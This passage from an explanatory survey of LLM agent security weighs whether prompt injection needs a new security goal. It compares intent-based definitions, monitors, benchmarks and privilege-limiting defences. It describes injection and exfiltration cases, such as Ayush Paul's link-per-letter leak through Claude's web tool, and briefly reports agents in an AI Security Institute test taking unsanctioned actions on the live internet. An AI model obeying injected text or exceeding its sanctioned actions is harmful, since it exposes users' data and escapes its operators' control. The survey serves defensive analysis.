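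The rewriting models were told to preserve the science, but they could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, equations and code. So the experiment doesn't fully separate content from presentation either. Li and colleagues say that clarity and exposition "legitimately matter" to a review. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that linguistic style could change an AI reviewer's verdict on the same research.

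False statements are harder to classify than style. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict, even though the judge could inspect the evidence for itself. Whether such a claim is task-irrelevant depends on what the "correct reasoner" in the definition knows:

- If the reasoner knows the facts, every lie is irrelevant, because a supplier's claim to be reliable doesn't make it reliable. The agent would then have to be immune even to lies that it has no means of detecting.
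- If the reasoner knows only what the agent can read, a convincing lie changes the correct answer. An agent that falls for the lie would then satisfy the formula.

The position paper seems to mean the version in which the reasoner knows the facts, since it says that self-praise doesn't change a paper's actual technical contribution. No agent could fully meet that standard, because an agent can't always know the facts. The agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel-refund example, for instance, can't always tell a forged approval from a real one.

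### What existing defences cover

Wenjie Qu's team assessed how well eleven defences enforce the four properties. They rated a defence "full" if it provably enforces a property and "partial" if it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker might get around.

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor and PIA-Detection, which look for injected instructions | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
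| TaskShield, which checks tool calls against the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed where a policy specifies it | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| DRIFT, which plans first and then checks for deviations | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| NemoClaw, which isolates OpenClaw in a sandbox | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R, which checks OpenClaw's actions and skills | Partial | None | None | Partial |
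| IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw, which combine several protections for OpenClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No defence fully enforces judgment or tool integrity. The assessment is based on how the defences work, not on new attacks, so a "partial" rating doesn't measure how much protection a user would get. Defences for general agents mostly restrict which tool calls an agent can make, and assume that the tools are trustworthy. The OpenClaw defences do more to contain untrustworthy tools, but have weaker controls on why the agent calls them.

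A later system with a similar name, described in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), leaves the same gaps. It checks whether a trusted source authorised each sensitive detail of an action, the action's effect, and the decision to carry it out at that moment. For example, an error log may be used to identify the file that failed, but not to approve a repair. In 400 coding episodes, the agent completed 231 tasks safely and carried out no unauthorised actions. But the system assumes that the tools can be trusted, and it doesn't assess whether a diagnosis or repair is any good.

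Wenjie Qu's team consider judgment integrity the least developed of the four properties, and harder to enforce than instruction or data-flow integrity. A system can keep untrusted text from influencing the choice of tool, but an agent reviewing a paper has to read it. The team expect critics to call the property too vague, and reply that its difficulty is a reason to name it, since existing defences have overlooked it. They also expect critics to say that the four properties together are too strong for practical systems. They answer that the standard is an ideal, like whole-program correctness, which computer scientists can define but can prove only for modest-sized programs.

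The answer about strength is convincing, because an unattainable standard can still be used to compare imperfect systems. The answer about vagueness is only partly convincing, because judgment integrity is also meant to guide benchmarks, and a benchmark has to label each addition as relevant or irrelevant. That label is easy to assign to a sentence of self-praise but not to a rewritten discussion of earlier work.

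### Faithfulness to the deployed purpose

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft begin with requests that contain no attack and need no extra permissions but are unrelated to the agent's purpose. The same request can suit one agent and not another. For example, a security agent may reasonably analyse a malicious prompt, but a travel agent should not follow it.

They define an agent's trusted intent by three sources:

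- organisational intent, *O*, which covers company policy, legal obligations and acceptable use;
- role intent, *R*, which covers the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent fills;
- developer intent, *D*, which covers the system prompt, the tools and the expected workflows.

If the sources conflict, organisational intent outranks role intent, which outranks developer intent (*O* ≻ *R* ≻ *D*). A lower source may settle what a higher one leaves open, but may not allow what a higher one prohibits. The user's request isn't a trusted source. It may be legitimate, mistaken or malicious, so the system has to judge it against the three intents.

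An Intent Profile, *P*, combines the three sources into one structured description without adding any authority of its own. Its five parts set out the agent's purpose, the functions it may perform, the tools it may use, the data it may handle and the boundaries it may not cross.

At step *t*, let *a*ₜ be the agent's behaviour and *h*ₜ the context in which it acts. *C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) is 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile, and 0 if it isn't. Over a run of *T* steps, the agent preserves intent if and only if

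*C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) = 1 for every *t* from 1 to *T*.

Copty and colleagues call it intent drift when *C* is 0 at any step. A single action is enough, though "drift" sounds gradual. Drift occurs only when the agent's own behaviour goes outside the profile, so receiving a malicious instruction doesn't count, and neither does ignoring or refusing it.

The private errand is therefore a violation if the company's policy restricts the assistant to company correspondence, even though the employee is entitled to use the assistant and wants the letters sent. The definition relies on the company's documents being authentic, but Copty and colleagues don't assume that the documents are complete or consistent with each other.

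### The benchmark of 887 requests

Copty and colleagues sort requests into four classes to test whether a profile helps. A benign request fits the profile, and an out-of-scope request falls outside it without hostile intent. An abusive request is a deliberate attempt to use the agent for another purpose, and a malicious one is an explicit attempt at an attack, such as stealing data. The private errand would count as out of scope if the employee didn't know the rule, and probably as abusive if the employee did.

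For each test case, software first chose an agent, an action, the correct label and a level of difficulty. A language model, GPT-5.4, then wrote policies, an agent configuration and a conversation to match. Another model, MAI-Thinking-1, checked whether the text fitted its label. Of 1,000 candidate cases, 887 passed all the checks, and these covered 35 agents. People reviewed 100 of the accepted cases and found 98 correctly labelled.

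A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classified the requests. The researchers always gave it the conversation and any tool responses, but varied the information it received about the agent. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's cases that the model identified with the share of its predictions for that class that were correct. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the four classes' F1 scores.

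| Information about the agent | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out of scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| Original policies and configuration | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| Intent Profile | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

With the original documents, the classifier accepted most out-of-scope requests as benign. The profile largely corrected this. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 35 agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 34-point gain in macro-F1 ran from 29.5 to 39.0 points, so the gain was not due to a few unusual agents. In a simpler test that only separated malicious requests from the rest, the profile-based classifier scored 72 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for PIGuard, a specialised prompt-injection detector.

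The gain is surprisingly large, given that the profile is derived from the same documents that the classifier could read in the second condition. Copty and colleagues attribute it to the way the profile organises the information. Using MAI-Thinking-1 both to extract the profiles and to check the test cases may also have helped. Each case had to match that model's interpretation of the agent to enter the benchmark, and the profile could have conveyed the same interpretation to the classifier. Extracting the profiles with a different model would show how much this matters. The policies were also short synthetic texts, whereas a real company's rules would be spread over many documents and systems.

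In one method, Copty and colleagues then used the profiles to remove or rewrite conflicting parts of the input before the agent sees them. In simulated responses, the agent fully refused the unwanted requests or fully carried out the benign ones 85 per cent of the time, averaged over the four classes. It did so 78 per cent of the time with DataFilter, an existing filter for injected text, and 69 per cent with no protection. Both methods succeeded on 66 per cent of the malicious requests, so all of the advantage over DataFilter came from requests that weren't malicious. Adding the profile to the system prompt averaged 83 per cent, compared with 80 and 81 per cent for two other ways of strengthening the prompt.

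### Detecting drift on AgentDojo

The researchers also tested a monitor that reviews what an agent has already done. They ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo without any defence and obtained 10,536 usable runs, all but 97 of them with an attack. AgentDojo judges whether an attack achieved its aim by checking the state of its simulated environment, so these labels don't depend on another language model. The attacker succeeded in 2,480 runs.

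Copty and colleagues compared their monitor with AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that audits an agent's actions against the user's request. All the monitors used GPT-4o and scored each run for suspicion from 0 to 1. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

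| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| With the agent's configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| With the Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |

The last three columns show what happens if an operator raises an alarm at any score above 0.5. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the monitor caught. The profile-based monitor would have caught about 50 more attacks than AlignmentCheck, but it would also have raised more than 700 false alarms, compared with about 100 for AlignmentCheck. Copty and colleagues give more weight to AUROC because the monitors use their scales differently. They report that the profile-based monitor did better at most thresholds, including strict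 ones that produce few false alarms, though an operator would have to find such a threshold to benefit.

The results are good evidence that a profile can help detect successful injections. They are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AgentDojo has only four agents and, in nearly all the runs without a successful attack, an attack was tried and failed. AgentDojo also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it can't test whether the monitor would catch a user who takes an agent outside its purpose. Catching such users was the main reason for defining security by the deployed purpose.

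### An injected order that fits the purpose

Some injected instructions are for tasks the agent was built to do. The attackers' goals in *AgentDojo* (2024) range from revealing a security code to sending a generic email, and sending email is ordinary work for a mail assistant. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) gives another example from the benchmark. A user might ask for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while an injected instruction tells the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris.

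The Paris booking could satisfy the definition of Intent Preservation. Reserving hotels is part of a travel agent's purpose, and an injected instruction causes drift only if the resulting behaviour conflicts with the profile. The context *h*ₜ may include the user's request, but the definition doesn't require the agent to fulfil it. The booking violates the definition only if the profile contains a rule against it, such as one that lets the agent reserve only what the user asked for.

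The monitor in the AgentDojo experiment had this kind of help. It had access to the user's request, and its profiles included rules on how far to trust tool outputs and where a tool's arguments may come from. It could therefore have caught the Paris booking without relying on the agent's purpose. Copty and colleagues don't report separate results for injected orders that fit the purpose, so the score of 0.949 doesn't show how well the monitor would have worked with the purpose alone.

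The two proposals give different verdicts on several of the test cases:

| Test case | Intent-to-execution integrity | Intent Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | Violated, because the order came from an outsider | Violated if the profile forbids sending such messages outside |
| The urgent requests | Depends on how much the employee delegated | Depends on the profile's rules about outside recipients |
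| The tool maker's copy | Probably violated, because the order came from the tool's maker | Depends on what the company allows the firm to receive |
| The flattering offer | Violated, because praise changed the ranking | Probably preserved, because ranking suppliers fits the purpose |
| The private errand | Satisfied | Violated |

An operator could require each action both to serve the user's request and to stay within the profile. The assistant would then refuse the private letters, and the travel agent would refuse the Paris booking. The flattering offer would still need a separate rule about judgment, because the employee asked for a ranking of the suppliers and the company allows it.

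Asking the user to approve each action wouldn't necessarily help in that case. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines personal agents that decide for themselves when to offer help. A provider that knows nothing about the user, and controls only the content about its own product or service, hides instructions in that content. The instructions lead the agent to use the user's private information to write a personalized argument for the provider's offer. The user still makes the final decision, but on the advice of an agent that is acting for the provider.

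## The view that wrong obedience cannot be ruled out and authority must be limited

Every proposal so far tries to define which inputs should direct an agent, or whose purpose it should serve. An agent can still break such a rule, because its language model has to read the text that might mislead it. Some security engineers therefore assume that someone will eventually mislead the agent, and limit what it can do when that happens.

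The difference shows up in the notation used for noninterference, where *A*(*t*, *u*) is the list of actions an agent takes given trusted input *t* and untrusted text *u*. Let *B* be the set of actions whose consequences the owner can tolerate. The goal is then that

every action in *A*(*t*, *u*) belongs to *B*, for every *t* and every *u*.

Untrusted text is allowed to change the agent's actions as long as those actions stay inside *B*, so nobody has to work out which sentence the model obeyed. It is hard to choose *B* and to enforce it with software that the text can't influence.

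### Why engineers could fix SQL injection

David C argues for this view by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's words into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL where the site expects a name, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there.

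Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's words separately to fill the gap. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so it never runs what arrives as data, whatever the visitor types. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, because companies are building models into most of their applications.

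A model has no such gap to fill, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to put instructions above anything found in data, or mark which text is data. David C thinks all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", with no equivalent of the capabilities that could fix Hardy's compiler.

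The argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't prove that nobody will ever build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. David C writes only that complete mitigation may never come. The argument also applies to the model rather than the whole system, so it is a reason not to rely on the model's own judgement as the barrier to injection. CaMeL separates instructions from data in the software around the model, and David C cites it as one of the first major publications on mitigating injection through design.

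### What the NCSC article recommends

David C first recommends that developers and the managers who own the risk understand that no product removes it. The second and most important recommendation is that designers assume an attacker who can get text to the model has direct access to every tool the model can call, and then work out the worst possible result. If that result is unacceptable, they should constrain the system with ordinary, deterministic code.

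His other two recommendations make an attack less likely but do not limit the damage. Developers can make injection harder by marking outside text as data, though he warns against filters that look for known phrases. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed calls may reveal it early.

For the design itself, David C repeats a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the agent may take at the start, and *P*(*s*) is the set that source *s* could take without the agent's help, then after reading text from sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the agent may take only the actions in

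*P*₀ ∩ *P*(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*s*ₙ).

This applies Biba's low-water-mark policy to permissions instead of integrity levels. An outsider who takes over the agent gains nothing, because the agent can no longer do anything the outsider couldn't already do.

Two older principles determine how to apply the rule. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* takes both from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Least privilege, the principle behind Progent, includes withdrawing any extra right as soon as a program has used it. Complete mediation means checking every access to every resource, not only the first access to each.

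### The mail assistant after an outside email

Suppose the company applies all three rules to its mail assistant, and an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail.

1. Under least privilege, ordinary code gives the assistant this morning's messages and a place to write the summary. It withholds the right to send, forward or delete mail, and leaves last month's finance messages out of reach.
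2. The code fetches all the messages before the model reads any of them. Otherwise the assistant would have to stop after the first outside email, because an outsider has no right to open the employee's mailbox.
3. The model reads the outsider's email, and its privileges fall. An outsider can put text in front of the employee by writing to them, and can do little else.
4. The model obeys the email. It asks to search for the finance messages and then to forward them. Under complete mediation, the code checks both requests and refuses both.

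| Action after reading the outside email | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the employee a summary | Yes | An outsider can also send the employee text |
| Leave a message out or slant the summary | Yes | The rules don't cover what a summary says |
| Search older mail | No | An outsider can't open the mailbox |
| Forward messages or reply to the sender | No | An outsider can't send from the employee's account |
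| Save a draft for the employee to check | Only by exception | An outsider can't write to the drafts folder, but a draft goes nowhere until someone sends it |

The theft fails even though the model did exactly what the outsider wanted. The company still has to control how the summary appears on screen, because EchoLeak got data out through an image that loaded automatically. The program should therefore display the summary as plain text.

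A coarser rule would forbid any agent from having all three abilities that practitioners call the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes this proposal. For an email agent, it could mean reading mail only from trusted senders, opening only part of the inbox, or writing only to approved recipients. The company can choose which ability to give up, and it doesn't have to track the source of every sentence.

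### AgentSandbox

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, a 2025 position paper by researchers at Purdue University and IBM, proposes a framework called AgentSandbox to show how the old principles would apply in practice. The framework divides the work between a persistent agent, which knows the user's profile and preferences, and a temporary one, which deals with the outside world and exists only until the task ends.

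In their example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris. A component called the data minimizer gives the temporary agent only the personal details the booking needs, so if a dishonest hotel service asks for the user's social security number, the agent doesn't have it. A flight search result contains an instruction to pay $500. A firewall checks everything that enters or leaves, and rejects the instruction because it doesn't fit the format expected for flight data. A final filter examines the temporary agent's answer before the persistent agent receives it. If an injected instruction still gets through, it should disappear with the temporary agent.

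The researchers tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table averages their results over the benchmark's four environments.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Injection detector that halts the agent | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

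(The paper's text gives the undefended agent's attack rate as 58.84 per cent, but that is its rate of completed tasks under attack.)

The tool filter, which Costa and colleagues also tested, is the simplest form of least privilege, in which the model gives up the tools it predicts it won't need. The filter stopped most of the attacks but lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by about 13 percentage points. With AgentSandbox, the rate fell by less than two points, which suggests that finer limits can interfere much less with ordinary tasks than crude ones.

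The researchers used one standard attack and didn't adapt it to the defence, so the test is little guide to how the defence would perform against a determined attacker. Parts of AgentSandbox also depend on a model's judgement. The policy for what the data minimizer releases is a set of prompts, which the system keeps revising to balance privacy against success at the task. Only the firewall's fixed rules come close to the deterministic safeguards that David C recommends.

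### What governments ask for

In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ edition, 1 May 2026), six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and the fewest privileges its task allows, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. A central service should check identity and authorisation on every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. A person should approve any action where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as deleting important records. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

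The agencies describe a procurement agent to show why reviewing permissions once isn't enough. An organisation gives the agent wide access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. The agencies also recommend ranking instructions and filtering for injections, so they treat limits on authority as one layer among several.

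UK advice has become more specific since then. In May the NCSC told organisations that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if they can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 August, after several incidents in which models had done things nobody had sanctioned, it added interim advice that formal guidance will replace. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre warned against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses it recommended a sandbox (an isolated environment) with network connections blocked by default. It also advised organisations to include every key and logged-in session an agent holds when assessing the damage it could do, and to be able to halt the agent immediately.

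An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows that these limits matter even without an attacker. Willison recounts that in late July the institute tested agents' hacking skills and, across 122 attempts, found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. As far as the institute knows, none succeeded. The agents had not escaped from a sandbox, since the institute had given them open internet access for the test.

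In the United States, NIST is still gathering views. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to limit the impact of an injection after it happens. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since begun a series of posts on the subject, and the second is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

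NIST is also planning overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed use cases. The page took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order changed the government's term for AI. The stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information and users", so NIST has kept the triad as its framework for agents and has not added a fourth goal.

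### Harm within the permitted actions

Limits on authority can't prevent an agent from doing harm with the permissions its task requires. In an example from the six agencies, an organisation lets an agent install software updates and gives it wide access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover both. Narrower permissions would have protected the logs, but any permission that lets the agent install a good patch could also let it install a bad one.

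The mail assistant has the same problem once it needs to answer outsiders. Suppose an employee tells it to reply to a supplier's question about a delivery. Under the rule of falling privileges, it can't send anything after reading the question. If the company exempts replies to the original sender, the supplier can add a request for its rivals' prices, and the assistant can include those prices in a permitted reply. The company could give the assistant only the file on that order, but the supplier could still extract what the file contains, which may be more than it should see.

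Deciding what belongs in the reply requires knowing what the reply is for. Least privilege similarly requires someone to specify the task before anyone can list the rights it needs. Progent uses a model to infer the task from the user's request. Limiting authority therefore still depends on working out the user's intent, but a wrong guess does less harm when permissions are narrow.

Reducing the assistant's authority would not help with the flattering offer, because the only permission the assistant needs is to show its ranking to the employee. With the urgent requests, the rule of falling privileges stops the theft, but it also stops the assistant from acting on an honest customer's urgent request.

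Written limits can have gaps too. Anthropic let Claude's web-reading tool open only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, so that an attacker couldn't make it visit an address containing private data. But Willison describes how Ayush Paul noticed that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. Such a gap is still easier to repair than a model's tendency to obey, because an engineer can find the faulty rule and change it.

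### The cost of tight limits and the value of approval

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful. Granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately after is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and these jobs are a large part of why people want agents.

The evidence that human approval can prevent the worst uses of wide permissions is poor. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its auto mode, which screens actions automatically, would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. The company was testing its own product, but the testers' behaviour fits the Frontier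 Model Forum's worry that people click through requests and create an illusion of oversight. Approval probably works better when requests are rare. Progent's reviewers had few expansions to consider, whereas a person who has to approve every email will soon stop reading them.

The case for accepting these drawbacks weakens as models improve. Willison reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Anthropic models in a test Anthropic commissioned, and that some 6,000 attempts by email failed to get a secret out of an OpenClaw assistant. He accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against any deployment in which one success could do irreversible damage. David C's argument allows for very low success rates and implies only that nobody can promise a rate of zero. The lack of such a promise matters far more for an agent that can empty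 a bank account than for one that sorts newsletters.

Limiting an agent's authority also protects against failures that better judgment about whom to obey would not prevent. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run malicious code from a downloaded archive. Willison corrected his first description of the attack and agreed that the model had not followed any malicious instruction from the website. A rule about which orders to obey would therefore not have stopped the attack, but a sandbox without access to passwords or the open network would have contained much of the harm.

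### Tasks to keep away from agents

David C says a task may not suit a language model at all if limits strict enough to make an agent safe would also make it useless. The six agencies go further, suggesting that organisations not only confine agents to low-risk work but also consider other ways to deal with repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value.

This answer is consistent, and it is hard to fault when actions are irreversible, but it is very strict as a general rule. An employee's mailbox is full of sensitive material, so a company that followed the agencies' advice exactly would not deploy the mail assistant at all. The Frontier Model Forum instead leaves deployers to weigh usefulness against security for each use.

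A company can also split a task between the assistant and an employee instead of ruling it out. The assistant could read the supplier's question and draft a reply but have no power to send it. The employee would check the draft and send it. This keeps most of the time savings when the employee handles a few such replies a day. At several hundred a day, the employee no longer checks them carefully, and the company must again choose between narrowing the task and accepting more risk.

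## Whether a new goal says anything that integrity does not

A company can limit what its mail assistant can do without naming the failure that occurs when the assistant obeys the wrong person. Proponents of the other views need a name for that failure, and they have chosen different ones. Some of their disagreement may be only about words, because "integrity" has had more than one meaning since Biba.

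A proposed goal adds something to confidentiality, integrity and availability if an agent can break it while all three hold. If every breach of the new goal also breaches one of those three, the new goal may still be a useful subdivision, but it isn't a fourth goal.

Besides passing this test, a new goal has to rule out a failure that somebody responsible for security would want to prevent. A rule that agents must never work on Sundays would pass the test, because an agent could break it without leaking, altering or blocking anything, but it wouldn't meet this second requirement.

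### The five cases under five standards

The result depends on what integrity means. In the narrow sense, which is close to the wording of US law, a system has integrity if no unauthorised party has altered its data. In the broad sense, which Raghavan and Schneier favour, the system must also not let untrusted sources steer its behaviour. The contextual security column uses Kim and colleagues' definition.

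| Test case | Narrow integrity | Broad integrity | Contextual security | Intent-to-execution integrity | Intent Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Holds | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken if the profile forbids sending such messages outside |
| The urgent requests | Holds | Broken, unless the employee's instruction covers the order | Depends on what the employee meant | Depends on how much the employee delegated | Depends on the profile's rules about outside recipients |
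| The tool maker's copy | Holds | Depends on whether the firm counts as trusted | Probably broken | Probably broken | Depends on what the company allows the firm to receive |
| The flattering offer | Holds, unless integrity includes accuracy | Broken | Unclear | Broken | Probably holds |
| The private errand | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Broken |

Availability holds in all five cases, but confidentiality fails in the first two, where the finance department's messages reach an outsider. Confidentiality also fails in the third if the translation firm had no right to see the message. The triad already covers these failures, whatever integrity means, so they can't show that it needs an addition.

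Suppose the outsider's email in the first case instead orders the assistant to send a stranger a birthday greeting. No secret gets out, no stored message changes and the mailbox keeps working, yet the assistant has taken an order from someone with no right to give one. If integrity has only its narrow meaning, the whole triad holds while contextual security and intent-to-execution integrity fail, so both goals add something to the triad. If integrity has its broad meaning, they add nothing here, because an untrusted source steering the assistant already violates integrity.

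### How much narrow integrity leaves out

The greeting adds a message to the employee's sent mail, so one could argue that it alters data. The official ratings of EchoLeak differ on a similar point. But almost everything an agent does leaves some record, so this reading would make almost every unwanted action a rather artificial data breach.

Narrow integrity can hold completely while an attack succeeds, as confidential computing shows. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys this technology, which runs software in a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor can also produce signed evidence of which code is running there, so that a remote customer can check it before sending any secrets. A company that ran its mail assistant this way could confirm that nobody had tampered with the code, but the assistant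 would still carry out the outsider's order.

Forough and colleagues write that the hardware protects against a dishonest cloud operator but doesn't stop the effects of prompt injection, because the attack works through "the meaning of data, not its origin or format". Like Raghavan and Schneier, they call the missing property semantic integrity, but in their own analysis they avoid broad terms and use nine narrower goals. These include execution integrity (the intended code is running) and tool-call integrity (nobody running the infrastructure has altered a call, and the system releases it only under the intended policy). This is a reason to keep a narrow sense of integrity in use, since engineers can check whether a system has it, and nobody could if the word came to cover too much.

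The flattering offer is a less settled case. ISO/IEC 27000, the international standard vocabulary for information security management, defines integrity as accuracy and completeness and doesn't mention who changed what. The assistant's ranking is information the employee relies on, and the praise made it inaccurate. On that reading, the case is a breach of integrity even without the broad sense of the term, as is any ranking the assistant gets wrong without a supplier's influence.

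### What broad integrity has to borrow

Broad integrity clearly settles the summary and the flattering offer, but the two cases between them depend on further decisions. The employee's own instruction let an outsider steer the assistant in the case of the urgent requests, so there would probably be no breach under Dongol's relative integrity. The verdict on the tool maker's copy depends on whether the translation firm is on the list of trusted sources. The designers of Fides put tool descriptions on that list, whereas *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats third-party tools as one of the two basic sources of danger.

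Taken literally, broad integrity rules out good work, as noninterference does, so it needs an exception for influence that somebody with authority has endorsed. Writing that exception requires deciding who may direct the agent, in what respect and for which task, which is most of what contextual security is about. The two goals agree on so many cases because both depend on this decision, and framing it as a question of endorsement doesn't make it easier.

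The verdicts on contextual security are uncertain for a different reason: its definition is short. Kim and colleagues include tool descriptions among the elements it governs, and translating doesn't involve sending copies to the tool maker, so the third case is probably a breach. In the fourth, the assistant has to read the supplier's offer, so the offer is admissible. But they also want an agent's actions to be "free from adversarial manipulation", and they don't say whether warm praise counts as manipulation. The private errand is unclear because they don't say whether the system prompt or the employee's goal takes priority.

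### The private errand

The private errand is the only one of the five cases in which broad integrity holds and one of the proposed goals is clearly violated. Nobody untrusted is involved, the letters contain no company secrets, and the mailbox keeps working. Intent Preservation covers something here that integrity does not because it includes another party, the organisation that deployed the agent, but it doesn't describe prompt injection any better than integrity does.

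However, Copty and colleagues' threat model weakens the example. It excludes requests that are out of scope but not hostile, because they involve no adversary. The experiments include such requests only because a defence has to distinguish them from attacks. If the employee doesn't know the rule about company correspondence, the case that best distinguishes Intent Preservation from integrity isn't an attack under this threat model, though a company may still want to prevent it.

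Integrity can also be read broadly enough to cover the errand. Biba defined it as adherence to a well-defined code of behaviour, and the company could say that its system prompt is the code. In that sense, the widest of the three, no proposed goal in the table adds anything as long as someone writes its requirements into the code. But every departure from the specification then becomes a breach of integrity, whether or not anyone attacked.

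### Integrity in the proposers' own words

The survey that proposes contextual security as a fourth goal seems to make the weakest case for it. In it, Kim and colleagues list seven security risks and match none of them to contextual security. They match unsafe data flows and leaks to confidentiality, drained resources to availability, and unsafe data flows, model mistakes, wrong instruction following and unauthorised actions to integrity. The only risk they match to no goal is that agents have many untrusted interfaces, which describes where attacks come in more than what they do.

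They define integrity broadly, to include making sure that malicious instructions don't manipulate an agent into unintended actions. This makes contextual security mostly redundant. A few paragraphs later, when they present contextual security as a complement to the older goals, they describe confidentiality and integrity more narrowly, as protecting "data correctness and secrecy". Contextual security is new only compared with this narrower description. Their table of defences also suggests that the goals overlap. It lists Conseca and Progent, the two systems they cite as sources for the new goal, as protection against wrong instruction following, model mistakes, leaks and unauthorised actions.

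*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* is more consistent, since it doesn't present contextual security as an addition to the triad. It describes attackers as trying to violate the confidentiality or integrity of "user data and agent operations", and its examples line up with its four conditions:

- Leaking data across privilege boundaries is a breach of confidentiality, and violates data isolation.
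- Carrying out commands for unauthorised sources is a breach of integrity, and violates source authorization.
- Pursuing objectives outside the agent's authorised scope is a breach of integrity, and violates task alignment.
- Performing a sequence of actions that doesn't fit a legitimate workflow is a breach of integrity, and falls under the two alignment conditions.

On this account, contextual security is a more detailed version of confidentiality and broad integrity. Under the third example, the private errand would also be a breach of integrity, although the published formula allows it.

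Wenjie Qu's team call all four of their properties integrity, which hides a difference between them. Most security engineers would say that one of the four, data-flow integrity, protects confidentiality, because it keeps login secrets out of a report to a teammate.

### Earlier additions to the triad

People were extending the triad long before LLM agents existed. In his 1998 book *Fighting Computer Crime*, the security consultant Donn Parker proposed expanding it to six elements by adding possession or control, authenticity and utility. He supported the additions with failures that the triad seemed to miss. A thief who steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN has control of the information before reading any of it. An owner who encrypts a file and loses the key still has the file, unaltered and secret, but it has no utility.

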